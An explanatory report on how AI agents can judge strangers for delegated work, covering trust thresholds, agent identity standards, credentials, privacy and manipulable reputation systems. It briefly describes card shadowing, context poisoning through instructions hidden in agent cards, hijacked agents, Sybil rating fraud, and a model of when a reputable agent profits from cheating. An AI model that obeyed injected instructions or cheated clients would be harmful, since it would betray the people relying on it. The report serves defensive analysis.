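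Bias can also be self-fulfilling. Şensoy (2014) modelled it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both cheat. One player's bias could give the others a reason to cheat, and could by itself determine whether the two sides ever trusted each other. A translator that expects to be distrusted whatever it does has less to gain from honest work.

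If delegators share their stereotypes, such a bias could spread from one to many. Burnett and colleagues found that agents can also use stereotypes to detect unwanted bias in others' opinions.

### Paying to find out

A delegator that hires only agents above its trust threshold learns nothing about the rest. Burnett and colleagues describe how this can leave a whole system "paralysed", because agents trust each other too little to interact and so never get the experience they need to build trust.

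Hiring a stranger who falls below the threshold is sometimes worthwhile, because the company learns how reliable the stranger is. In the translation example, a stranger's first job with the check leaves the company 3.5 units worse off than using its own sub-agent. If that job goes well, the second leaves it 1 unit worse off, and from the third the stranger is the better choice. A company that drops the stranger after its first failure recovers these losses, on average, if it expects at least 20 similar contracts. A company that tolerated an occasional failure from a good translator would recover them sooner.

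The spread of the Beta distribution also matters here. A translator with two successes and no failures and one with 299 successes and 99 failures both score 75%, so the rule rates them equally for a single contract. But the first is the better choice for a company with many more contracts to come, because it could turn out to be excellent, while the second is almost certainly mediocre.

Teacy, Chalkiadakis and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Untrustworthy Service Providers*, show how to value information about a provider. The information is useful only if it could change the agent's choice, either because an untried provider proves better than the current favourite or because the favourite proves worse than the runner-up. Their agent estimates how much it would gain in each case, weights the gain by its probability, and adds the result to the provider's expected value.

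The researchers tested the exploring agent, which gives a bonus for information, in a simulated market where agents appraise paintings and can buy opinions from others. Five sellers of opinions were very accurate, 20 were middling and 15 were poor. The exploring agent beat every finalist from two years of an international competition by a factor of more than 1.6. An agent with the same model of the market but no information bonus came second to last of 11. The researchers had deliberately made good sellers scarce to reward exploration. When good sellers were as common as middling ones, the exploring agent did only about as well as the previous champion.

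Language models do not reliably explore on their own. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model delegate arithmetic questions to one of two peers, one correct 60% of the time and the other 50%. In each of 50 rounds, the model saw both peers' records and chose between them. Over 30 runs, GPT-5 and two older models usually committed to one peer within the first few rounds and stayed with it, even when it was the worse one. UCB, a standard formula that scores each peer with an estimate that becomes less optimistic as evidence accumulates, mostly settled on the better peer.

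Picking the wrong peer in this test lost only about five correct answers in 50 rounds, but the loss would be larger if the peers differed more in quality. In the team's larger experiments, telling models to balance exploration against exploitation often worked worse than choosing peers at random, while a selection algorithm that added a bonus for uncertainty improved results. A purchasing agent would therefore do better if code, rather than the language model, decided whether to try a stranger.

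A delegator can also learn from early jobs by paying for closer supervision. In a simulation by Burnett and colleagues, 40 delegators chose among 500 potential partners over 500 rounds, while some agents left and new ones replaced them. Delegators that relied on trust alone gained about 1.8 units per round. Those that could also pay to monitor how hard a partner worked gained about 2.4, and those that could also use the partner's reputation as an incentive gained about 3.6. They monitored heavily at first and less as they learned, but never stopped entirely because newcomers kept arriving. Delegators lost 1 unit from a failure and gained 12 from a success, so trying a stranger was far less risky than in the translation example.

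One company may pay for a trial that benefits others. If its purchasing agent publishes a good review of the newcomer, every other buyer can use that review for free. Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, argues that employers hire too few inexperienced workers for this reason, unless the workers can compensate them for the risk. The new translator would struggle to do so, because the company is 3.5 units worse off with it than with its own sub-agent, and the fee is only 1 unit. Even if the translator worked for nothing, it would have to pay the company another $75 to make the trial worthwhile.

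Pallais tested the argument on oDesk, an online marketplace for freelance work. According to her 2016 registry entry, 3,767 people applied for ten-hour data-entry jobs at $3 an hour or less. She hired 952 of them at random and gave each a public evaluation, either detailed or brief. Both being hired and receiving a detailed evaluation improved workers' later employment. Under assumptions she calls plausible, the benefits to the market exceeded the cost of the experiment. This suggests a marketplace for agents could gain by paying for newcomers' first jobs.

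The human result may not fully carry over to agents, because an operator can create new agents far more easily than a freelancer can create new identities. If a marketplace paid for every newcomer's first job, one operator could register many agents to collect the money. A dishonest translation agent also has no reason to cheat on a harmless document, so a trial with one tests skill better than honesty.

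### How the task changes the threshold

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that affect delegation, and four of them correspond closely to terms in the rule.

Verifiability is how easily the delegator can tell whether the work is right. When checking is easy and accurate, as it often is for code with automated tests, c is low and d is high, so the delegator needs little trust. Open-ended research is at the other extreme. Tomašev and colleagues recommend splitting a task that is hard to verify into smaller pieces until the delegator can check each one. For example, the purchasing agent might ask for the liability clauses separately from the dates and quantities, which it could check against the Polish text on its own.

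Reversibility and criticality both affect L. If the company can correct a bad translation before it signs, it loses some time. If it has already signed, the same mistake may cost the full 100 units. Criticality is how serious the consequences of failure are. A job one row further down the table can require about ten times as many clean jobs before it can go without a check.

Checking an agent's output cannot catch a leak of sensitive data. Suppose the purchasing agent leaves the confidential prices in the contract, and half of the translator's possible failures are leaks, each causing a loss of 100 units. The check finds 95% of mistranslations but none of the leaks, so it catches 47.5% of all failures. The threshold rises from 73.3% to 93.6%, so the translator needs 14 clean jobs to reach it instead of two. Tomašev and colleagues, who discuss data sensitivity under "contextuality", note that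 a task which needs little background information is easier to give to an agent the delegator trusts less.

Applying the rule also takes time and money. Tomašev and colleagues count the delegator's computing time, negotiation, drawing up a contract and verification as delegation overhead. Even a translator that was certain to succeed would be worth only 5 units ($150) more than the company's own sub-agent. If finding, assessing and checking a stranger costs more than that, no stranger is worth hiring for this contract.

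Tomašev and colleagues use the term "complexity floor" for the point below which a task is too small to justify this overhead. A four-cent weather report falls below it, so the agent should just buy one. A low price alone does not put a task below the floor. Deleting a customer database takes seconds and costs almost nothing, but an agent that hands the job to a stranger may have no way to get the records back.

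## Checking who the stranger is and who answers for it

A translator with 41 successful jobs and no failures scores 42/43 under the Beta count, or 97.7%. That is above the 95.5% the purchasing agent requires to use a translation without checking it. But the score applies only if the agent that answers is the one that did those jobs. A 2.3% chance of reaching an impostor that always fails would lower the overall chance of success to 95.4%, just below the threshold.

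Knowing who operates the translator can also reduce the loss from a failure. If the company expects to recover half of the loss, it falls from 100 units to 50 and the threshold falls to 91.7%, so the translator needs 10 clean jobs instead of 20. But the full loss in this example is only $3,000, and pursuing a foreign operator for half of that could cost more than $1,500.

Software can check an identity in seconds without a reviewer if the company has already decided whom its agents should trust to vouch for that identity.

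### Reading and checking the agent card

The purchasing agent first reads the translator's agent card. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees A2A, describes the card as a file that identifies the agent and lists its skills, address, and required login method. Operators publish the card at a standard address on their own domain, and some catalogues also list cards.

At this stage, everything on the card is the translator's own claim. The card can also be dangerous to read, because its text goes into a language model. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes two attacks that the security company Palo Alto Networks identified. In shadowing, an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address where clients send work. In context poisoning, the attacker hides instructions in the card's descriptions or example prompts.

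The client next checks the card's signature. The operator signs the card with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A change in spacing or in the order of the fields would break the signature, so the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* has both sides convert the card to a standard form before signing or checking it. The signature identifies the key that made it and may include a web address where clients can fetch the public key.

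A valid signature proves that nobody has altered the card since the holder of the key signed it, but not who the holder is. An attacker could copy the translator's card, change the address, sign the copy with a new key and publish that key on the attacker's own website. The copy's signature would be valid. To catch this, the purchasing agent needs a trustworthy source for the public key. A2A lets clients keep a list of keys from providers they know, but a stranger's key won't be on it.

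Signing is also optional for operators under A2A. A client should verify at least one signature before trusting a card, but the specification doesn't require this. AG2's *card signing*, a guide to a framework for building agents, explains that a server can alter its card for each request and sign the altered version. Two clients could therefore receive different cards from the same agent, both with valid signatures.

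Few organisations publish cards. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) reports that a survey of a large catalogue of software interfaces found cards from 65 of 22,341 providers. Many of those providers may not run an agent, so the low share is weak evidence of how agent operators regard the standard. The errors in the cards are clearer evidence of a problem, because a client that followed the specification could read only ten of the 65. The purchasing agent would fail at the first step with the other 55.

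### Linking the key to a domain

The translator shows that it holds the private key by signing a random number that the purchasing agent has just chosen. The number is new each time, so a recording of an earlier answer would not work. *ATTP* (Sharif, 2026), a draft protocol for agent identity, includes a challenge of this kind. Passing it proves that the other party can use the key now, but a thief with a copy of the key would also pass.

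The purchasing agent then has to connect the key to a name. Websites do this with certificates. A certificate authority, which browsers accept as a trust root, asks an applicant to prove control of a domain, for instance by publishing a code the authority chose. The authority then signs a certificate that links the domain to the applicant's key. A2A uses the same system and advises clients to check the server's certificate against trusted authorities.

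If the translator's address is translator.example, a valid certificate proves that the purchasing agent has reached whoever controls that domain. The card may also list an established firm in Warsaw as the domain's owner, but an ordinary domain certificate does not prove this.

The Agent Name Service (ANS) adapts domains and certificates to agents and connects them with a public record called a transparency log, according to its *Verifiable identity for AI agents*. An operator proves that it controls a domain and registers its agent under a name that includes a version number, such as ans://v1.0.0.payments.example.com. Another agent can then check that the name belongs to the domain, that the registration is current and that the registered agent holds the right key.

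The log makes it harder to show different registrations to different clients. Because the entries are public and hard to change unnoticed, a domain's owner can search them for agents it never registered. This helps only if somebody checks, and by then the purchasing agent may already have sent the contract to an impostor.

ANS is still at an early stage. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced on November 10 that ANS had joined it with the support of 11 organisations. According to Le Fil IA's *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026), a machine-written summary of a French news article, the specification consists of seven documents, all at version 0.1.0 or 0.2.0. The project calls them drafts on its website, although the Linux Foundation's announcement described the specification as formalised. An employee of GoDaddy,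 the domain-name company that first published the code, proposed on November 16 to relabel the documents "Active", but the project had not adopted the change by November 19. Developers can already run a working version of the registration system, the log and a verifier.

### Credentials from other organisations

A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name that leads to a document listing its owner's public keys. The document can be on a website, a blockchain or elsewhere, so the owner need not depend on one central registry. ERC-8004 registrations on Ethereum also give an agent an identity without a domain. By itself, such an identifier only lets the purchasing agent confirm that it is dealing with the same key holder as before, so it does not help at a first meeting.

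Verifiable credentials add statements from other parties. For example, a translators' association could sign a credential stating that a particular identifier belongs to one of its member firms. The translator presents the credential and proves that it holds the identifier's key. The purchasing agent can then check the association's signature without contacting the association.

This proves that the association made the statement. The statement's reliability depends on how carefully the association checked. The purchasing agent also needs a reason to trust the association, because an operator could invent one and have it certify all of the operator's own agents.

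Some designs grade the evidence for an agent's identity. Hood (2026), in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, proposes three tiers for agents that use a protocol called AGTP:

- Tier 1 agents have proved control of a domain, appeared in a transparency log, or proved control of both a domain and a blockchain address. They also need a certificate from a recognised authority.
- Tier 2 agents name an organisation but have not proved the connection. They carry a warning and can only look things up, unless they have an additional certificate.
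- Tier 3 agents are experimental and must stay out of real use.

The translator would need to be in Tier 1, because the draft requires Tier 1 for payments and for work between organisations. The draft treats all three routes into Tier 1 as equally strong, which is debatable. A domain check ties the agent to a name that others may already know, while a log entry shows that somebody published a registration.

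A delegator should also be careful about where it learns an agent's tier. Hood lets the agent's server state the tier in every reply, and if the operator has declared one, the server must state that tier even when the registration record differs. A purchasing agent that reads only the reply is therefore relying on a claim and has to check the evidence behind it.

The draft separates an agent's tier, which measures proof of identity, from its trust score, which measures conduct. A Tier 1 agent can score 0.30 and a Tier 2 agent 0.85. New agents should start between 0.40 and 0.60, close to the 50% that the Beta count gives a newcomer.

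Hood describes the text, last updated on October 30, 2026, as an early working draft. He submitted it as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and it has no formal standing there. Sharif's competing draft, *ATTP*, has five trust levels instead of Hood's three tiers, so a delegator that accepted both would need a rule for comparing levels with tiers.

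### What the principal allowed

A translator that proves its identity may still lack its operator's permission to accept confidential contracts. The purchasing agent is also a stranger to the translator, which has to check that the machinery company allowed its agent to spend $30 and send out this document.

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) sets out checks for organisations that expect customers to send agents in their place. The organisation verifies the signature of whoever runs the agent. It then checks that the customer's permission covers the exact action, has not expired and has not been cancelled. Finally, it applies its own limits, such as a spending cap or a request for fresh confirmation before anything irreversible. Loosemore writes mainly about consumers but expects much of this to apply between businesses.

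For the translation, the company could sign a permission that lets its purchasing agent spend up to $50 on one contract before 5 p.m. The translator can check the signature, the amount and the time. If all three are in order, someone with the company's key granted the permission and the request fits its terms. These checks can't show whether the company wants this particular request, because an attacker who had taken over the purchasing agent could use the same permission to send a different document. Loosemore therefore wants the receiving organisation to set its own limits too.

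Many agents will arrive with no evidence. Loosemore points out that an agent working through a customer's own browser or app may look exactly like the customer. A valid login then shows control of the account, but not whether a person or an agent is using it.

### Admitting an unknown client

A2A requires the translator to authenticate each request as its card specifies, and the purchasing agent has to get the credentials outside the protocol. If an employee must open an account with the translator to get them, the first connection still needs a person, even though the agents can do everything after that themselves.

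MCP servers have the same problem when an unfamiliar agent wants to use their tools. For remote servers, MCP uses OAuth, a common standard for giving software limited access to an account. Developers traditionally registered their software with each service by hand, which works poorly for an agent that finds a new server mid-task. Two newer methods avoid manual registration.

With dynamic client registration, the agent's software sends the server its name and other details and immediately receives an identifier. The details are only the software's own claims, so an attacker can register under any name. The November 2025 version of MCP recommends a second method, in which the software uses a web address as its identifier. The server downloads a description of the software from that address, which confirms that whoever controls the domain published the description. This does not always prove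 that the software making the request is the software described, because another program on a user's computer could present the same address.

Neither registration method determines what the agent may do after the server admits it. In the most common form of OAuth, a person logs in and grants access. These methods therefore remove the need to introduce the software to the server by hand, but a person may still have to approve the connection.

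The OAuth group and a group that works on identity for running software discussed these identifiers in a joint session at the IETF's 127th meeting, in San Francisco in November 2026 (Flanagan, 2026, *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*). They examined a distinction that OAuth has often blurred, between the identity of a program and the identity of one running copy of it. The translator's operator might run 500 copies, one of which an attacker has hijacked. The purchasing agent could not tell from the program's identifier which copy it had reached.

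Flanagan also asks what information a service needs when an agent creates a subagent for part of a task. The translator might hand the liability clauses to a subagent. The purchasing agent could reasonably check that the subagent has permission to read them without needing its name. A separate exploratory session at the meeting covered tracing how agents delegate and interact.

### Withdrawing an identity

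A key or permission may stop being valid because a thief has copied the key or the operator has shut the agent down. The A2A specification forbids clients from using expired or revoked keys, but a client can follow that rule only if it is told when a key has been revoked.

Reid and colleagues see no reliable way to tell everyone who might rely on a decentralised credential that it is no longer valid. Current systems instead make credentials expire quickly. A thief who steals a key at a random moment and cannot renew the credential can use that credential for half its lifetime on average. That is three and a half days for a credential that lasts a week and 30 minutes for one that lasts an hour.

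An agent whose credential expires every hour needs 8,760 renewals a year. Software can handle that number, but the issuer has to stay available, and if a renewal fails, the agent could lose its credential partway through a job. Reid and colleagues consider frequent reissue a poor fit for long-running agents.

A central service could report a credential's current status, and Sharif's draft includes a switch for revoking an agent instantly. But agents that depend on such a service have to decide what to do when it is unavailable. Hood has not yet specified how an agent loses Tier 1 status if its operator no longer controls the domain or a log withdraws its entry. Until he does, someone could buy a lapsed domain while other agents still treat the old registration as verified.

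### What a valid identity leaves open

The translator could pass all these checks and still translate badly. It could also be dishonest, or be following instructions that an attacker hid in the last document it read. In that case its key would still work, its domain and registration would be unchanged, and its operator might not know anything was wrong.

Web certificates have the same limitation. A fraudster who registers a domain that resembles a bank's can get a valid certificate for it, because the certificate authority checks only who controls the domain. Rudra (2026), in *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*, compares ANS to the domain name and certificate with which a website proves its identity. According to Agent Name Service, ANS establishes identity, and applications decide what another agent may do. Ghumare likewise advises clients to verify a card's signature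 and then decide separately whether to give work to the organisation behind the key.

Identity systems can miss a change in an agent's ownership, though their supporters sometimes promise to detect it. Sine (2026), in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, imagines a company that uses an agent to choose between suppliers. One supplier buys the agent and steers it towards its own products, but keeps the agent's software and domain the same. Sine writes that ANS would let businesses verify who operates an agent and whether its ownership or software has changed. Checking the domain alone would not detect this takeover, because the domain stays the same. A registry could reveal the new owner only if somebody reported the sale or the registry investigated it. Special hardware can attest to which code is running, but that would not reveal a change of owner either.

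Verified identity does make other evidence more useful. The purchasing agent can base its starting estimate for a new translator on the record of the operator's other agents, but only if it can verify that the operator runs the translator. Otherwise any newcomer could name a respected operator on its card and benefit from that operator's record.

### Who should vouch for agents

All these checks end with a trust root. An employee could choose a few trust roots once, and software could then check thousands of strangers against them. People disagree about which organisations should act as trust roots.

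Sine, GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, argues for using domains to identify agents because the domain name system already supports identity for websites and email, and no single company controls it. If each platform built its own identity system, he expects that agents would work best with their platform's preferred partners and the market would split into closed groups. GoDaddy sells domain names and contributed to ANS, so it stands to gain if every agent needs one. The argument still has some force, since most companies own a domain and would not need a new authority to issue them a name. It is weaker for a person who runs an agent at home and has no domain.

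Supporters of decentralised credentials want identity to carry more information than a domain does. The credential company Indicio, in Singal's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026), presents them as a way to give agents trusted identities and delegated authority. The translator could hold credentials from a business register, its professional association and its insurer. The purchasing agent would then have to decide which of these issuers to trust, and it may not know the institutions in the translator's country.

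Platforms can act as gatekeepers now because they already have their customers' accounts and payment details and can expel agents that misbehave. Reid and colleagues give the example of Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets the merchant and both banks recognise that an agent made a purchase. But they note that a platform has no incentive to issue identities to agents it does not control, and that self-hosted agents have no comparable issuer. ARIA's objection to giving one large platform so much control applies here too.

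Reid and colleagues concluded in August 2026 that the standards for decentralised identifiers and credentials are mature, but that no widely trusted issuer exists to make agents' credentials meaningful. They compared this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free certificates automatically, but found no single party with the standing or funding to do the same for agents. They suggested that a standards body could do it with government money, and reported that none had.

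Three months later the Linux Foundation adopted ANS, which put domain-based identity under a neutral organization, but ANS is still a set of draft specifications and not yet a widely trusted issuer. The comparison with Let's Encrypt is also limited. Let's Encrypt could issue certificates cheaply because a computer can test control of a domain in seconds. An automated issuer could check agents' names the same way, but it would have more trouble establishing that a translation agent's operator is a real firm with the money to pay for the agent's mistakes.

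### Privacy for the people behind agents

Flanagan worries mainly that identifying agents may expose the people who use them. Someone might ask an agent to find a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview they are keeping secret from their employer. Those instructions would reveal much more than a list of the websites they visited. If several services could link the agent's activities to one another and to its user, they could piece together the user's health, finances and plans.

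Reusing an identifier can reveal a company's secrets too. If the purchasing agent used the same identifier with a Polish translator, a freight company and a customs adviser, anyone who combined their records might guess that the machinery company was about to sign with a supplier in Poland.

One reply is to ask for less information. Flanagan points out that a service can establish an agent's authority to act without knowing who granted it, and Loosemore thinks an organisation should not ask for more information about a person than it needs. The translator needs to confirm that it will be paid its $30 and that the sender has the right to share the contract, but it may not need the name of the employee who requested the translation.

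Another reply is to have the agent reveal only the facts on its card that a particular partner needs. *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, applies this method, called selective disclosure, to agent cards. The issuer signs a hash, or scrambled version, of each fact, and the partner checks the revealed facts against the signed hashes. The purchasing agent could, for instance, prove that its spending limit is above $30 without revealing which department it works for.

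Even when an agent hides facts about itself, the translator and the freight company can match their records if it shows both the same signature or key. To prevent this, it would need a separate credential for each. Separate credentials make it harder to work out who should pay when something goes wrong, and Flanagan considers working that out perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents at all. An agent that uses a new identifier with every partner also starts each relationship without a track record, however well it has behaved before.

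## Judging a stranger by ratings and references

A delegator that has never used an agent can draw on the experience of others that have. If 20 companies have each hired the Polish translator once and all 20 translations were good, the purchasing agent can add those jobs to its Beta count as if it had ordered them itself. The translator then scores 95.5%, just reaching the threshold for unchecked work. A company that needs one contract translated a month would take 20 months to build the same record alone.

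This works only if the reports are true and the jobs were similar. The purchasing agent can allow for doubt by giving each report less weight. At half weight, 20 good reports count as ten, and the score falls to 91.7%.

A translation agent that started this morning has no ratings, and without them it struggles to get the work that would earn them. The first company to hire it pays for a trial that benefits the rest, so each company does better to wait for another to go first. If they all wait, nobody hires the agent. This can happen even when every agent in the market is honest, and it gets worse when dishonest agents can pose as newcomers.

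### Why free names make newcomers suspect

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who told false stories to an online support group for people with eating disorders. When the members found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and then to another. After a similar hoax, a group for parents of premature babies began to verify its members, and the suspicion discouraged some genuine newcomers.

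Friedman and Resnick study the problem with a game that pairs players at random each round for a prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 1 point each, and two who cheat get nothing. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 2 points, and the partner loses 1. After each round, some players leave and newcomers take their places. Everyone can see what each name has done before.

If players cannot change their names, they can all keep cooperating by cheating only those who broke the rules in the previous round. A player that breaks the rules by cheating gains 1 extra point, but in the next round it has to accept a loss of 1 instead of a gain of 1, a difference of 2 points. Cheating therefore gains a player nothing on average, as long as it has at least an even chance of staying for another round.

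If players can change names at will, one that cheats can take a new name, and the others will treat it as a newcomer. The players could threaten to stop cooperating forever after a single offence, but then one mistake or one malicious player would end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better than one in which established players treat newcomers badly for a while and newcomers put up with it to earn their standing.

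Newcomers have to do enough unpaid work before buyers trust them to cancel the gain from cheating. Suppose a competitor would pay a translation agent $3,000 for a client's confidential price list. If the agent can change its name for free, starting again has to cost it at least $3,000 in lost income. At $30 a job, that is 100 unpaid translations. An honest newcomer has to do the same 100, because buyers cannot tell it from a cheat that has just changed its name.

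An entry fee of $3,000 would have the same effect, and buyers could then trust newcomers immediately. Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee only moves money from one party to another, whereas a slow registration process wastes everyone's time. But a fee keeps out honest participants who cannot afford it. Friedman and Resnick instead propose giving each person only one pseudonym per community, through an issuer that keeps the person's real identity private. For AI agents, the issuer would have to limit the number of names per operator, and an operator could get around the limit by setting up more companies.

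### One operator posing as many reviewers

Free names also let one operator use many at the same time. Researchers call these Sybil identities, after John Douceur's paper *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which showed that a network without a central authority to vouch for identities cannot reliably keep them out. The network could make every participant solve a computing puzzle at the same moment, so that one computer could not solve enough puzzles for a hundred names. That works only if all participants have similar computing power, but an operator of AI agents can rent as much as it can pay for.

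The translator can give itself the 20 good ratings it needs by inventing 20 Sybil customers. Halving the weight of each rating doesn't prevent this, because the translator can invent 40 customers instead.

EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed for file-sharing networks in 2003, gives more weight to ratings from highly rated participants. Each participant divides one unit of trust among the others that have served it well. A participant's score is the sum of the shares it receives, each multiplied by the giver's own score. Because every score depends on other scores, the system repeats the calculation until the scores barely change.

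This rule alone would reward a ring of Sybil identities that rate only each other, because trust that flows into the ring never leaves it. EigenTrust therefore reserves some of the trust for a few peers that the network's designers trust from the start:

t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

Here t is the list of scores, C holds the shares that participants give each other, p divides the reserved trust among the starting peers, and a is the fraction reserved. All trust now originates with the starting peers, so a thousand Sybil identities score zero if no participant with a score above zero has rated any of them well.

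An honest newcomer also scores zero. To give newcomers a chance, each participant chooses a partner with a score of zero 10% of the time. That is reasonable for downloading a song, but few companies would send one in ten of their confidential contracts to an unrated translator. The starting peers are also a trust root, so whoever picks them decides whose opinions count. If the translator does a few honest jobs for a starting peer, it gains real trust that it can pass on to its own Sybil identities.

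### References that an agent carries with it

Buyers may also have no reason to share what they know. A company that has found an excellent cheap translator might prefer to keep its competitors from hiring it. In *Certified Reputation* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006), the agent seeking work, which benefits from good references, collects them from past clients and shows them to new ones, as a job applicant would. In the paper's tests, agents that used these references found better partners sooner than agents that did not. *FIRE* (2004), an earlier model by the same researchers, combines such references with the delegator's own experience, reports from witnesses, and trust based on an agent's role.

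If each client signs its reference, the purchasing agent can check the signature in a fraction of a second without searching for witnesses. But the translator chooses which references to show. Suppose it did 25 jobs and shows only the 20 that went well. The purchasing agent would count 20 successes and no failures, and calculate a score of 95.5%. The score for all 25 jobs is (20 + 1) / (20 + 5 + 2), or 77.8%, which is high enough only for work that somebody checks.

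The purchasing agent could detect the omission if a marketplace numbered the translator's jobs or published the total. The agent would still need to know whether the clients were independent of the translator, since a Sybil identity can also sign a reference.

### A field test of open ratings

Under ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for agents with no existing relationship, anyone can register an agent, and anyone except the agent's owner or authorised operator can rate it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to May 13, a total of 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 ratings. The standard's third registry, for independent validation, was not yet running on these networks.

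| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no feedback once flagged ratings are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
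| Median cost of manipulating a score | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues call the services in the second row live, but they counted services listed in the registration files, so some may not respond. Most of the other registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% never had a web address for a registration file. An empty registration is not necessarily a fraud, because an operator may reserve a name for later, and some platforms register identities in bulk and hand them out. An account linked to one platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them to separate addresses.

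A more serious problem is that the ratings use no common scale, so one reviewer may enter stars out of five while another enters a percentage, a response time or a month's revenue in dollars. Labels do not solve this, since Ethereum ratings labeled "review" had a median of 4, but a quarter of them were 86 or higher.

The registry also calculates a plain average, and reviewers can enter almost any number. To move an agent with n ratings and an average of m to a target score of τ, an attacker needs a single rating of

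(n + 1)τ − nm

The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would reduce its score to zero.

If the registry limited ratings to between 0 and 100, an attacker would need n(τ − m) / (100 − τ) perfect ratings, rounded up, to raise an agent's average from m to τ, where n is the number of ratings the agent already has. An agent with four ratings and an average of 85 could reach 90 with two more. The median agent in the study needed only one. Scoring agents by their median rating instead would stop a single extreme rating from deciding the result, but agents averaged only about two to seven ratings each. Eight fake ratings would outnumber seven honest ones and could set the median, and they would cost about three cents on BNB Smart Chain.

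Hardly any ratings come with evidence that the reviewer used the agent. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings included neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. Xiong and colleagues also found that only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent anyone the kind of transfer that x402 uses.

These prices undermine the purchasing agent's thresholds. At the median cost per rating, the 20 good ratings a translator needs for unchecked work would cost it about 5 cents on Base or $1.10 on Ethereum. The two it needs for checked work would cost about half a cent on Base. Even an honest newcomer might buy two ratings to escape the newcomer's trap.

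Xiong and colleagues compare the cost of an attack with what agents earn. Among the agents on Base whose payments they could identify, the median agent had received $0.70, which is 259 times the cost of manipulating its score. This does not show that an attack would be profitable, because the attacker gains only if buyers rely on the score when choosing an agent. The study did not measure whether anyone lost money because of a false rating.

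The standard's designers warn that unfiltered ratings are open to Sybil attacks. They expect other services to choose reliable reviewers and calculate scores, and never meant buyers to use the raw average. The study therefore shows the ratings such a service would have to work with. Filtering by reviewer could help a buyer that already knows which reviewers to trust, but a purchasing agent that has never used the registry doesn't know this.

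### How the flagging worked and where it could be wrong

A new blockchain wallet needs money to pay transaction fees. Xiong and colleagues looked up which wallet first sent money to each reviewer, then traced that wallet's own first funder, and so on. They grouped reviewers with a common source and linked groups across blockchains if the same address had funded them. They left out money from smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain, because many unrelated people may use the same one.

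Some groups of reviewers behaved in ways that are hard to explain if their reviews were independent. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all the ratings there. These reviewers gave a score of exactly 70 in 73.2% of their ratings.

But different people may control wallets that share a funder. A cryptocurrency exchange may pay withdrawals to thousands of unrelated customers from a single wallet, and a platform may give each new user a small starting balance. This method could group those strangers together. Xiong and colleagues call the groups "candidate" campaigns. The blockchain does not record who controls a wallet, so researchers cannot use it to count the false alarms directly.

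The method can also miss real campaigns. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract, which the main rule ignores. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. An attacker could also avoid detection by funding each wallet from a different exchange.

Even reviewers correctly grouped as coordinated may not be dishonest. A testing service, for example, might use dozens of wallets to rate thousands of agents. Xiong and colleagues measured how flagged ratings changed the scores of agents that also had unflagged ones. On Ethereum, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 11.0 points, as one would expect from reviewers promoting their own agents. On BNB Smart Chain, they lowered it by 9.1 points, which could reflect either attacks on rivals or strict automatic testing.

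The share of coordinated reviewers is therefore less certain than a figure with decimal places makes it look. The lack of evidence and the low cost of a rating do not depend on the flags, and they are reason enough for a purchasing agent to ignore the raw scores. Another reason is that, for 159 agents rated on both the BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains, the two scores were practically unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. If both registries measured how good an agent is, their scores should agree more than that.

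### When a good reputation makes cheating pay

Even a rating system with no fake reviews has a weakness if agents can easily get new names. A good reputation is supposed to keep an agent honest because it would lose that reputation by cheating. But a good reputation also brings in more business, which gives the agent more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) works out which effect is stronger.

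In their model, an agent's business depends on its average rating and on how much evidence supports that rating. In each period the agent handles business worth v. If it is honest, it keeps a share f as its fee. If it cheats, it takes a larger share θ, pays a cost k to start again, and continues with the small amount of business that a new name attracts. The agent stays honest if continuing is worth at least as much as cheating and starting again. In the simplest case, where reputations change very slowly and the agent has posted no stake, the condition is

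fv / (1 − β) ≥ θv − k + βV₀

β is the value the agent places on a dollar in the next period compared with a dollar now, and V₀ is the value of the business it would have under the new name.

Suppose an agent handles $10,000 of its customers' money a month, charges 6%, and could steal 70%, the shares used in the paper's simulations. If β is 0.9, a lifetime of honest fees is worth $600 / 0.1, or $6,000. Cheating brings in $7,000. If starting again under a new name costs $500 and that name is worth $54, cheating is worth $6,554, so the agent cheats. An agent that handles $3,000 a month would get $1,800 from honesty and $1,654 from cheating, so it stays honest. With these numbers, cheating becomes more profitable than honesty above about $4,460 a month.

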